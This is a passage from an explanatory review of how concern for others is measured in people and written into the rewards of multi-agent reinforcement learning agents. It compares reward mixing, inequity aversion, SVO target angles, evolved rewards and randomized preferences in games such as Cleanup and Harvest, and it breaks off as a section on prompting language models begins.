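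*Social Preferences and Environmental Externalities* (Campos-Mercade, Ek and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by using official records and a main outcome chosen in advance. The researchers asked 3,718 Swedes whether they would take money for themselves if it cost each of 20 other people $0.50. Without telling the participants beforehand, the researchers then looked up how much waste each participant's household produced. The most prosocial people's households produced 0.15 standard deviations less unsorted waste than those of the least prosocial, which is about the difference between a household with one adult and a household with two.

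The game did not measure SVO, and some of its results are hard to explain by how much participants valued other people's payoffs. Almost half of the participants (47%) turned down $50 that would have cost the others $10 in total. Someone who weighed only the two amounts would refuse only if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than five of their own, which is an SVO angle of about 79°. Hardly anyone shows that much concern on the slider. Many participants may instead have followed a rule against harming others. Some may have wanted to look considerate, and they could expect to give up little money by refusing because the researchers paid out the choices of only one participant in 200.

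Prosocial participants also reported flying less, by 0.19 standard deviations, but they were no more careful with energy and water. To find out why, Campos-Mercade and colleagues asked a separate group of Swedes how much each behaviour matters for the environment. Prosociality was most closely related to avoiding flights, which the second group considered very important, and least related to turning off the lights, which they considered least important. Concern for others seems to affect behaviour mainly when people believe what they do makes a difference to others.

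## How is a concern for others written into a learning agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability based on what the agent observes. The training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Later rewards count too, but each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. When several agents learn together, each normally learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. In a social dilemma, such agents tend to learn to defect.

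The points an agent gets from its environment are its extrinsic reward. The designer can add an intrinsic reward, which *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) defines as "any interpretable term added to a reward function". The algorithm trains only on the sum of the two. In Kelley and Thibaut's terms, the extrinsic reward is the given payoff and the sum is the effective payoff.

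### Mixing rewards

The simplest way to make an agent's reward depend on another agent is to average the two agents' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on this mixture:

training reward = (1 − m) × own reward + m × other's reward

An agent with m = 0 is selfish, and one with m = 1 learns only from its partner's reward. At m = 1/2, both rewards count equally, which corresponds to an SVO angle of 45°. At m = 1/3, the partner's reward counts half as much as the agent's own, which matches the weight of 1/2 used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma.

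Peysakhovich and Lerer studied a stag hunt in which two agents who hunt together get 2 points each, and an agent who forages gets 1 point whatever the other does. They varied the payoff for hunting alone. If it is −2, a selfish agent does better by hunting only when its partner hunts more than 3/4 of the time. With m = 1/2, the agent's reward is the average of both agents' points, so hunting alone and foraging while the partner hunts are both worth −0.5. Hunting is then better when the partner hunts more than 3/8 of the time.

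The lower threshold matters because learning agents start out acting roughly at random and then adapt to each other. If both hunt often enough early on, each gets more reward from hunting than from foraging, and both learn to hunt. Otherwise both learn to forage. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising m for either agent widens the range of starting points that lead to the joint hunt. One prosocial agent can be enough, because a selfish partner also does best by hunting once the first agent hunts reliably. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

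In groups of five, the effect of making one agent prosocial depended on who interacted with whom. It greatly improved the chance of a joint hunt when that agent was in the centre and the other four each played only with it, but had little influence when everyone played with everyone. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's payoff.

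The stag hunt is also a favourable case because both players agree on the best outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent. They recommend keeping m at or below 1/2, so that the agent gives up points only when the total rises. The altruistic housemates who let their food spoil would exceed that limit.

Mixing rewards can also make learning harder. Much of a partner's reward doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so including it adds noise to the agent's learning signal.

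### Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced two games that researchers still use to test added rewards. In both, five agents move around a grid, see only the area near them, and get 1 point for each apple they eat.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in water some distance away and slows their growth. Once waste covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. Each episode starts with the waste just beyond that level, so no agent can eat until one leaves the field to clean. Cleaning earns no points, so an agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if every agent stays, no apples grow.

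In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of regrowing an apple if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. With none nearby, nothing grows there again. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but a group that picks too quickly strips the field for good. When *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* trained selfish agents in a later version of Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing and groups of five to seven destroyed them. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the future loss from the apples it picks.

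Agents in both games can also fine each other with a beam. A fine costs the sender 1 point and the target 50.

The noise that Peysakhovich and Lerer described shows up clearly in Cleanup. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained groups of agents on mixed rewards in nine games, varying how much each of the other agents' rewards counted relative to an agent's own. The table gives the average total reward for three of the games, including Gift Refinement, in which tokens become more valuable when agents give them away.

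| Weight on each other agent's reward | Cleanup | Harvest (open field) | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 | 342 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 | 505 |

In Cleanup, a weight of 1 earned little more than half as much as a weight of 0.5. If incentives were all that mattered, a weight of 1 would always do at least as well as any other, because every agent would be working for the group's total. Guo and colleagues suggest that it did worse because an agent that receives everyone's reward has trouble telling which of its own actions helped, and because an idle agent receives as much as a busy one. Results at weights of 0.5 and 0.75 varied widely between runs, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The drop from 1,260 at a weight of 0.25 to 970 at a weight of 1 is more reliable, since those runs varied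 much less.

### Inequity aversion over time

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion instead of a mixed reward. The original formula compares final payoffs, but agents in Cleanup and Harvest collect points one at a time over a long episode. Suppose two agents alternate, with one of them eating an apple at each step. At every step, one agent gains one apple more than the other, just as it would if one agent ate every apple and the other got none. Comparing rewards step by step would therefore give the same amount of inequality in both cases.

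To avoid this, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade with time. Each agent's smoothed reward e is:

e (now) = γλ × e (one step ago) + reward now

λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, the gap between the two agents who take turns settles at about 0.5, while the gap between the agent that gets every reward and the agent that gets none climbs towards 10.

The training reward of agent i in a group of N is then:

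u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

The sums run over all the other agents j. As before, α sets how strongly an agent dislikes having less than others, and β how strongly it dislikes having more. Hughes and colleagues compared these dislikes to envy and guilt, and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

That value of β is much smaller than the 0.4 needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it multiplies an accumulated lead, and the agent incurs the resulting penalty at every step. With γλ at 0.9, an agent that eats an apple at every step while the others get nothing builds up a lead of almost 10. It then loses about 0.5 points per step, half the value of each apple.

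With α at 5, falling behind is penalized far more heavily. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is 2 and each of the four others has 6. The average gap is 4, so the agent loses 20 points per step. If it fines one of them, its own smoothed reward falls to 1 and the target's drops far below that. The agent then loses 18.75 points for the three remaining gaps of 5, which is 1.25 less than before. That reduction is larger than the 1 point it gives up to impose the fine, so the agent benefits immediately, and the fine keeps reducing the penalty until the target has made up its loss.

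In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. In groups of five agents that disliked having more than others, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. An agent that is ahead can learn by trial that cleaning shrinks its lead, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining a free rider makes it poorer but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

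In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt. A single agent that disliked having less than others was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that picked too many. It fined them just as they were overharvesting, so they learned to hold back, but the group lost a large part of its reward to fines. Five guilt-prone agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Hughes and colleagues think guilt gave them a confusing signal, because who is ahead changes quickly with the position of the apples.

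When Hughes and colleagues then delayed the added reward, guilt no longer produced cooperation in Cleanup, and envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. They conclude that the added reward helps with temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which past action caused a present result. Selfish acts in these games pay off immediately, while the harm comes much later, when fewer apples grow. Learning algorithms are bad at connecting events that far apart. A penalty for inequality arrives soon after the selfish act, so it warns the agent before the harm appears.

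The experiment supports the claim that timing matters. But timing would matter even if the added reward worked only by making cooperation more valuable to the agent, because any late reward is hard to learn from. An agent with perfect foresight would respond to a slightly delayed penalty almost as it would to an immediate one. So how an added reward changes behaviour depends on what the algorithm learns, as well as on which outcomes the reward formula ranks higher.

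In simpler games, the same rewards led agents to give up points. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms. One room held all the apples, and a button sent any uneaten ones to the other room. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but guilt-prone agents often did. In another game, one agent started with half as many apples as its neighbour and could press a button to destroy the neighbour's. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

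Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilt-prone agents are "quite exploitable", because they sustain cooperation only if they make up a large part of the group. An agent without guilt can stay in the field and eat while the others clean.

Guilt and envy may also be less reliable in Cleanup than these results suggest. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) tested a four-agent version in which inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively. Training on the group's total reward led one agent to take nearly all the apples while another mostly cleaned. The paper's method, which balances individual and collective reward at each policy update, did better on the lowest individual reward and on the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any agent gets very little.

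### Aiming for an angle

In 2020, McKee and colleagues built SVO into learning agents by giving each a target angle. They calculate the angle of the rewards the group is actually getting, and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for any difference between the two:

actual angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

training reward = own reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|

The rewards in the first line are smoothed as in Hughes and colleagues' design. The constant k sets the penalty's strength. McKee and colleagues set it to 0.1 in Cleanup and 0.2 in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

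Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is 6 and the others average 2. The actual angle is 18.4°, which is 26.6°, or 0.46 radians, below the agent's target of 45°. With k at 0.2 and angles in radians, the agent's reward falls by about 0.09 at that step.

Under this penalty, the angles describe different preferences from the ones psychologists mean. In Griesinger and Livingston's model, a person at 45° cares about the joint total. An agent with a 45° target incurs a penalty whenever the rewards are unequal, even if it has less, so it is closer to an inequity-averse player. The angle also doesn't depend on the overall size of the rewards, so two agents with 1 point each meet the 45° target as well as two agents with 100 each.

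The difference is larger at 0°, because an individualist doesn't care what others get, while an agent with a 0° target loses points whenever the others get anything. This gives it a reason to keep their rewards low. At 90°, the agent should care only about others, but it still gets the full point for every apple it eats. With k at 0.2, the penalty can't exceed about 0.31 points per step.

These features may help explain results from Guo and colleagues, who used the penalty in all nine of their games. In Cleanup, agents with a 45° target had a total reward of 51, compared with 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. A group that shares very few apples equally already meets the 45° target, so its members have little reason to clean.

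McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, replaced the penalty with a weighted sum:

training reward = own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ

This design projects the rewards onto a line at angle θ, as in Griesinger and Livingston's model, which amounts to giving the others' average reward a fixed weight of tan θ. For two agents, it ranks outcomes exactly as reward mixing does. At 45°, an agent with 6 points whose partner has 2 gets a training reward of 5.66, the same as if both had 4. The 2020 agent would prefer the equal split if it lost no points by it, because the penalty would disappear. Researchers call both designs SVO, so a result for "45° agents" is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

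McKee, Bai and Fiske tested the projection in Coins, a game for two players of different colours. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. At 45°, taking the other's coin is worth 0.71 − 1.41 = −0.71, so the agent should leave it. The same holds at any angle above 26.6°, where the other's reward counts more than half as much as its own. In training, agents at 0° took every coin they could, and their combined score stayed around zero. Agents at 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they came to avoid the other player's, and their combined score rose well above zero. People who later played with both kinds rated the 45° agents as much warmer and slightly less competent.

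### Combining altruism and fairness

A fixed weight on others' rewards can lead to very unequal results, because one agent's loss is acceptable whenever another gains enough. Inequity aversion limits this, but it can be satisfied when everyone is equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two concerns in one formula. They posted the paper in July 2026, although it has a 2022 conference imprint and compares the new agents only with older designs. For two agents with positive returns, the formula is:

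utility = (s × own return^ρ + (1 − s) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number s is the weight an agent puts on its own return, and ρ controls how much it cares about equality. At ρ = 1, it doesn't care at all, and the formula is ordinary reward mixing. As ρ falls, a low return for either agent lowers the utility more, and at very negative values only the worse-off agent's return counts. Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the point where agents ignore inequality, but in their formula that point is ρ = 1.

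The table shows how an agent with s = 0.3, one of the settings Wei and colleagues used, values four ways to split 8 points.

| Own return | Other's return | Utility at ρ = 1 | Utility at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

An agent with ρ at 1 gets the highest reward by giving all 8 points to its partner, while one with ρ at 0.2 does best by keeping about 2 and giving away the rest. Two agents with ρ at 0.2 have less incentive to settle into an arrangement where one does all the work and the other eats all the apples.

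Hughes and colleagues' smoothed rewards measure how well each agent has done so far. Wei and colleagues instead apply their formula to returns, the discounted total of the rewards each agent goes on to collect, so an agent that cleans gets credit for the apples that others eat later.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts fail, with ρ at 0.2. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for pairs of inequity-averse agents. Selfish pairs, and pairs trained on their average reward, always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider. The new agents earned 0.31 points per step between them, compared with 0.18 for pairs trained on average reward, 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish pairs. When cleaning always worked, the advantage was smaller, and both agents cleaned in six of ten runs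 instead of three.

In Harvest, with ρ at 0.6, the new agents earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity-averse agents and 0.49 for selfish ones. These figures come from a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the difference. The selfish agents shared their apples almost perfectly equally, so there was little room to improve fairness.

Further runs separated the effects of the two concerns. Putting more weight on the partner's return led agents in Cleanup to clean more. With a lower ρ, agents divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly, but the total amount of cleaning did not clearly change. In Harvest, even a strong preference for fairness did not stop groups of five from overharvesting. The main comparisons involve only two agents, and Wei and colleagues note that their agents tend not to punish free riders, so the results don't show that the design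 solves the problem of exploitation in larger groups.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with seven agents. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return, plus a weight w times the sum of the logarithms of the others' returns. The logarithms make a given gain count for more when it goes to an agent that has little. For two agents, this objective ranks outcomes the same way as Wei and colleagues' formula when ρ approaches 0.

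With w = 1, groups in Cleanup ate about 120 apples per episode. Groups trained on the plain sum of rewards ate about 40, and only two of the seven agents learned to harvest. The best results came from w = 0.7, so here too it helped for agents to count their own returns somewhat more. But training lasted only 300,000 steps. The groups trained on the plain sum might have caught up with more training, since Guo and colleagues' agents did learn to cooperate in Cleanup from a fully shared reward.

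Logarithms also make the required concern depend on where the payoff scale starts. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player needed a weight of 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so suppose every player gets 1 extra point in every outcome. With logarithms, the required weight is then 0.29, or 0.55 if the bonus is 10 points. Without logarithms it stays at 2/3, because a fixed bonus doesn't change what anyone gains or loses by cooperating.

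### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

Most of these designs assume that a point means the same for every agent. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong when it doesn't. In one example, two prisoners play a prisoner's dilemma, but the second has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first gets one year and the second gets six. If only the second defects, they get three and five. Defecting cuts the second prisoner's disadvantage from five years to two, so a dislike of having less gives them an extra reason to defect on someone who is cooperating.

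Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's smoothed reward by its lowest and highest values so far. In the example, rescaling by each prisoner's possible sentences puts both at 0.67 when they cooperate, so neither is behind. They also give agents with more influence on the environment a stronger social term, and let agents compare themselves only with those nearby. In their experiments with unequal agents, cooperation emerged faster than under the original methods. However, the rescaling involves a moral choice, because it treats the prisoner sentenced to six years as no worse off than the one sentenced to one year. Someone who cares about equal outcomes might object.

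All of these formulas also need the other agents' rewards as inputs. A simulation can supply them, but outside a simulation an agent usually sees only what others do. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies this prediction to the others' observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place, and uses these estimates instead of the true rewards in the social preference.

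In Cleanup, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion, they produced more in total and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. Smoothed rewards make an agent that has just cleaned look badly off, although apples will soon grow for it. To address this, Mohamed and colleagues add an estimate of what each agent can expect to earn from its current position.

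Their agents did less well in Harvest, where the large penalties from the beam made rewards harder to predict. Agents that saw the true rewards produced more in that game, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The method also works best when all agents get rewards for the same things. If they don't, an agent judges how well another is doing by what it would be rewarded for itself, and may help the other agent get something that agent has no use for.

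## What happens to a group of agents when the setting changes?

In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch to test how the target angle affects a group. They picked five agents at random for each episode, so each agent played with changing partners. In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, they drew each agent's target from a bell curve with an average of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°. The standard deviation was between 5.6° and 11.3°, so agents in a mixed population still had fairly similar targets.

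The table gives the average total reward and an equality score, which ranges from 0, if one agent gets everything, to 1, if all agents get the same amount. Each row covers either 4 uniform or 16 mixed populations per game.

| Population | Target angle | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
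| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° on average | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° on average | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° on average | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° on average | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° on average | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The totals seem to cover all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives averages close to the median rewards that McKee and colleagues report. If so, agents in the best Cleanup populations averaged about 65 points per episode, compared with about 19 for uniform altruists.

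### A small change can do nothing or a great deal

In Cleanup, raising the average target of a mixed population from 15° to 45° added about 6 points to the total. Going from 45° to 60° added 312, and from 60° to 75° another 1,620. At 60° the standard deviation between populations was 335, more than the average total, so some of these populations probably learned to keep the water clean while others never did. In HarvestPatch the total rose more gradually, although half of the gain between 15° and 75° came between 60° and 75°.

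Part of the reason is that in the version of Cleanup that Guo and colleagues built, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so a little extra cleaning earns nobody anything. The penalty formula also matters. When rewards are equal, an agent with a 45° target incurs no penalty, but an agent with a 75° target loses about 0.05 points per step and can reduce that loss by making apples grow for the others.

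Guo and colleagues used the same penalty in uniform groups and found that the total jumped at other angles in other games. In Coins, it rose from 12 at 0° to 160 at 45° and then hardly changed. In Gift Refinement, it stayed between 104 and 107 up to 67.5° and reached 228 at 90°. An angle that works well in one game may therefore have no effect in another.

### Division of labour among altruists

Uniform altruists earned far more than the other uniform populations, but a minority of them got most of the reward. Their equality score in HarvestPatch was 0.29, which is what a population of 30 would score if about nine agents shared everything equally and the other 21 got nothing. Their score of 0.41 in Cleanup corresponds to about 13 agents sharing everything. McKee and colleagues found that most agents in these populations worked for the others, while a smaller number specialised in collecting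 the apples.

This arrangement is attractive because of how the penalty is calculated. An agent with a 90° target avoids the penalty only if it gets nothing while others get something. If five such agents in Cleanup share the apples equally, each is 45° short of its target and loses about 0.08 points per step, for a group total of 0.39. If one agent takes every apple instead, the other four meet their target and lose nothing. The group's total penalty then falls by more than half, to the 0.16 points per step that the fifth agent loses for being 90° off, though that agent also gets a point for each apple.

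The altruistic housemates in the earlier example let food spoil because each left it for the other. Populations of learning agents can avoid some of that waste, since a few agents learn to eat what the rest leave. The drawback is that their roles become fixed. According to McKee and colleagues, the agents that did the prosocial work kept doing it no matter how much the make-up of their group changed between episodes.

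Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern with only two agents in Cleanup. When they made the weight on an agent's own return extremely small, the agents shared both rewards and cleaning much less equally, even though the formula also favours fairness.

A high equality score does not guarantee a good result either. Uniform populations at 45° had the highest score in HarvestPatch, 0.97, but earned less than half as much as the altruists. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median rewards, which are low both when the group earns little and when most of the reward goes to a few agents.

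### Do agents reach their targets?

To see how the target angle affected individual agents, McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, with an average target of 75°, and observed it for 100 episodes. Agents with higher targets ended up in groups where the others received relatively more. Each extra degree of target was associated with about 1.5 more degrees of actual angle in HarvestPatch and 2.1 in Cleanup. Overall, though, the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets called for.

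Some shortfall was unavoidable. An agent meets a 75° target only when the others' average reward is about 3.7 times its own. Five agents can't all receive less than the average of the other four, so they can't all meet targets well above 45°.

Agents with higher targets behaved in ways that suited each game. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch, which allowed the patch to regrow. They also kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, an agent with a target 10° higher cleaned about 17 more units of waste per episode. Agents with higher targets also tended to leave for the water while they could still see apples, instead of waiting until the field was empty. These results come from one population per game, which McKee and colleagues picked from those that did well, so they don't show how often cooperation succeeds.

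### Does variety help?

McKee and colleagues argue that mixed populations produce better and more adaptable agents than uniform ones. In HarvestPatch, the median reward was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the medians were 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the angles chosen. Although the targets average 45° across both the uniform and the mixed populations, earnings change so unevenly with the angle that a few settings decide the result. In Cleanup, the populations averaging 75° earned 86% of the mixed populations' total, and no uniform population was set to 75° for comparison.

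Mixed and uniform populations share only one average target, 45°. At that average, mixed populations earned 764.1 in HarvestPatch and uniform ones earned 665.9, but the standard deviation among the mixed populations was 236. In Cleanup, both earned almost nothing. With the average held constant, a wider spread of targets seemed to help slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high. In Cleanup, the effect of spread wasn't statistically significant.

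McKee and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by testing several values on uniform altruists and keeping the one that gave the highest total. Uniform populations at 0° and 45° might have done better with another value, which would narrow the gap in the pooled comparison. This tuning can't explain why the mixed populations at 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform altruists in Cleanup, because it favoured the altruists.

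Guo and colleagues' uniform groups partly fill in the missing comparison. They did well in Cleanup at 67.5° and better still at 90°, so a group can evidently cooperate at a high angle without any variety. But the higher total at 90° counts against the idea that 75° is simply a better angle than 90°. If 75° were no better for McKee and colleagues' agents either, variety would explain much of the 1,938.5. The two experiments used different maps and learning algorithms, so testing a uniform population at 75° in the original set-up would give much better evidence.

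The evidence is clearer that mixed targets make agents behave differently from one another. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that the actions of agents in HarvestPatch varied more in mixed populations than in populations with no added reward. A uniform added reward did not affect this variation.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested whether such variety is useful to a newcomer. In versions of the stag hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, they trained four agents together with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, using the weighted sum of rewards instead of the penalty. They added a fifth agent at 90° for a fourth game, in which players eat mushrooms. Some mushrooms reward only the eater and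 some reward only the others. In all four games, agents with higher angles made more cooperative choices, while selfish agents trained in the same way behaved much alike.

Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a selfish newcomer to do well against them. Finally, they tested the newcomer with unfamiliar partners and scored it from 0, the worst result of any agent in a test, to 1, the best.

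| Game | Newcomer trained with mixed partners | Newcomer trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

The gains are tiny, and the losses are somewhat larger. In another version of the experiment, the newcomer also trained against copies of its partners from earlier in their training. Selfish partners then gave better results in all four games. In the stag hunt, the newcomer did learn a useful strategy from mixed partners, cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

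The partners' angles explain the failure in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, where an agent's best move depends on the other's only if its angle is between 14° and 33.7°. All four partners fell outside that range, so they ignored what the newcomer did. The newcomer therefore lost nothing by always defecting, and it kept defecting against test partners that would have rewarded cooperation. Madhushani and colleagues compared mixed partners only with selfish ones, so they did not test whether a uniform group of altruists would have done as well.

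Variety among agents can also help when all of them are purely selfish. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) found that such agents can learn to cooperate in a repeated social dilemma if some learn faster than others.

### Letting evolution choose the setting

Since the right setting depends on the game, a designer may prefer to let the agents find it. Wang, Hughes and colleagues did this with artificial evolution in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018). They gave each agent a second, very small neural network that calculated its added reward from the recent rewards of all five players. Each agent learned its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a slower timescale, the training program replaced the less successful reward networks with copies of the more successful ones, making small random changes to the copies.

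The results depended heavily on what counted as success. At first, each agent had its own reward network, and the networks whose owners earned the most points survived. In Cleanup these agents did no better than agents without an added reward, which earned about zero, and in Harvest they did only moderately better. An agent whose reward network favours cleaning collects fewer apples than partners who stay in the field, so evolution tends to eliminate that network.

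Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. One was to match agents by how cooperative they had recently been. In Cleanup, agents that had cleaned a lot played with each other, as did free riders. Generous agents then benefited from each other's work, and groups earned high rewards in both games. Matching did not help agents without reward networks. It also requires a reliable sign of who is cooperative, which a designer may not have.

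The other way was to give all five players in an episode the same reward network and judge that network by the group's total reward. The policies still competed on individual reward. With this change, randomly formed groups did as well as the matched ones, and as well as the agents whose inequity aversion Hughes and colleagues had set by hand. Because all five players shared a reward network, it could no longer score higher by making one player exploit the others.

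The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, a simple rule was enough, which Wang and colleagues interpret as rewarding an agent when other agents are rewarded. In Harvest, the network had two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because it also had to discourage agents from taking too much. This fits the earlier finding that guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

With evolution, the designer didn't have to choose a weight but still had to decide that the group's total was what mattered. The method also needs the other agents' exact rewards, as hand-written formulas do.

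### Random and uncertain preferences

A fixed concern for others leaves an agent open to exploitation. Baker (2020) tried to avoid this in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* by changing the agents' preferences at random in every episode. The training program divides the agents into random teams, some with only one member. For each agent, it then draws a random weight for every team member's reward, including the agent's own, and scales the weights to add up to 1. If an agent's weights are 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for its partner before scaling, it trains on two-thirds of its own reward plus one-third of its partner's.

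During training, agents see only noisy versions of the weights that determine how they share rewards, and the amount of noise varies by agent. An agent that can't tell whether another agent is a teammate has to judge by the other agent's actions. After training, Baker tested the agents in the original game, with no shared rewards and no noise.

In Baker's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 4. An agent therefore gains by cooperating, even in a single round, if it weights the other's reward more than half as much as its own. This holds for three-quarters of the random weights that teammates can draw, so in training an agent meets partners with and without good reason to cooperate.

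Selfish agents in this game learned to defect every time. Agents that had trained with random preferences cooperated with each other and defected against a partner that always defected. Baker also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- When both agents saw the same noisy weights, they learned to defect.
- When the agents saw different weights but had the same amount of noise, they cooperated, but often kept doing so with a partner that always defected.
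- When teammates shared rewards equally and there was no noise, agents never learned to reciprocate.

In a version with three agents, one watched the other two play before taking its own turn. It usually cooperated with an agent it had seen cooperate and defected against one it had seen defect, even though it had never played that agent before. Agents were less reliable when they had to remember who had been a good partner over many rounds.

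The method also produced alliances. In a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, selfish agents died about equally often. Agents with random preferences had fewer deaths and a higher average reward, but in some runs up to 90% of the deaths fell on a single agent, which the other two kept away from the food. As with the uniform altruists, the group did better overall but the results were very unequal.

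Baker reports totals in Cleanup and Harvest comparable to those of earlier methods, and the noise made no difference in either game. All of these experiments used small groups. Learning was also slow in the survival game, where 1,000 rounds of training took about 3.8 million episodes.

### How people respond to the agents

A group may also include people, whose reactions depend on more than their score. McKee, Bai and Fiske had 501 people play Coins with agents at 0° or 45°. Half of the agents were also clumsy, because the program made half of their moves random.

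In the first of three studies, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds and earned $0.10 per point. They rated each agent's warmth and competence and compared the agents in pairs. They preferred the 45° agents to the 0° agents. Among the 0° agents, they preferred the clumsy one, perhaps because a skilled selfish player takes more of the other player's coins.

People's scores predicted which agents they preferred, so they may simply have liked the agents that let them earn more. But their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence predicted their preferences better, and still helped predict them after controlling for scores. The second study, with 99 people, raised every payoff so that nobody could lose points. The preferences were the same, but scores predicted them much less well.

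People face no consequences for saying they prefer an agent, so the third study gave 301 participants a real choice. Each participant played one round with a single agent, then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each additional point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while perceived competence had no significant effect.

These studies covered only two angles and one game, so they can't show whether people would like an agent at 75° or 90° even more. They do suggest that people will take advantage of a considerate agent. Some players, including one who "stole some of their coins because it was easy", wrote that they felt guilty about how they had treated the 45° agents.

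## Can a prompt set a language model's social preferences?

A prompt can make a language model more or less generous, but the effect varies widely between models and is sometimes the opposite of what the designer instructed. One difficulty is that a language model already has habits of sharing and cooperating before it is prompted, whereas a reinforcement learning agent pursues only the rewards its designer specifies. The language model picks up these habits from human text and from later training on answers that people approve of.

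### What models do without instructions

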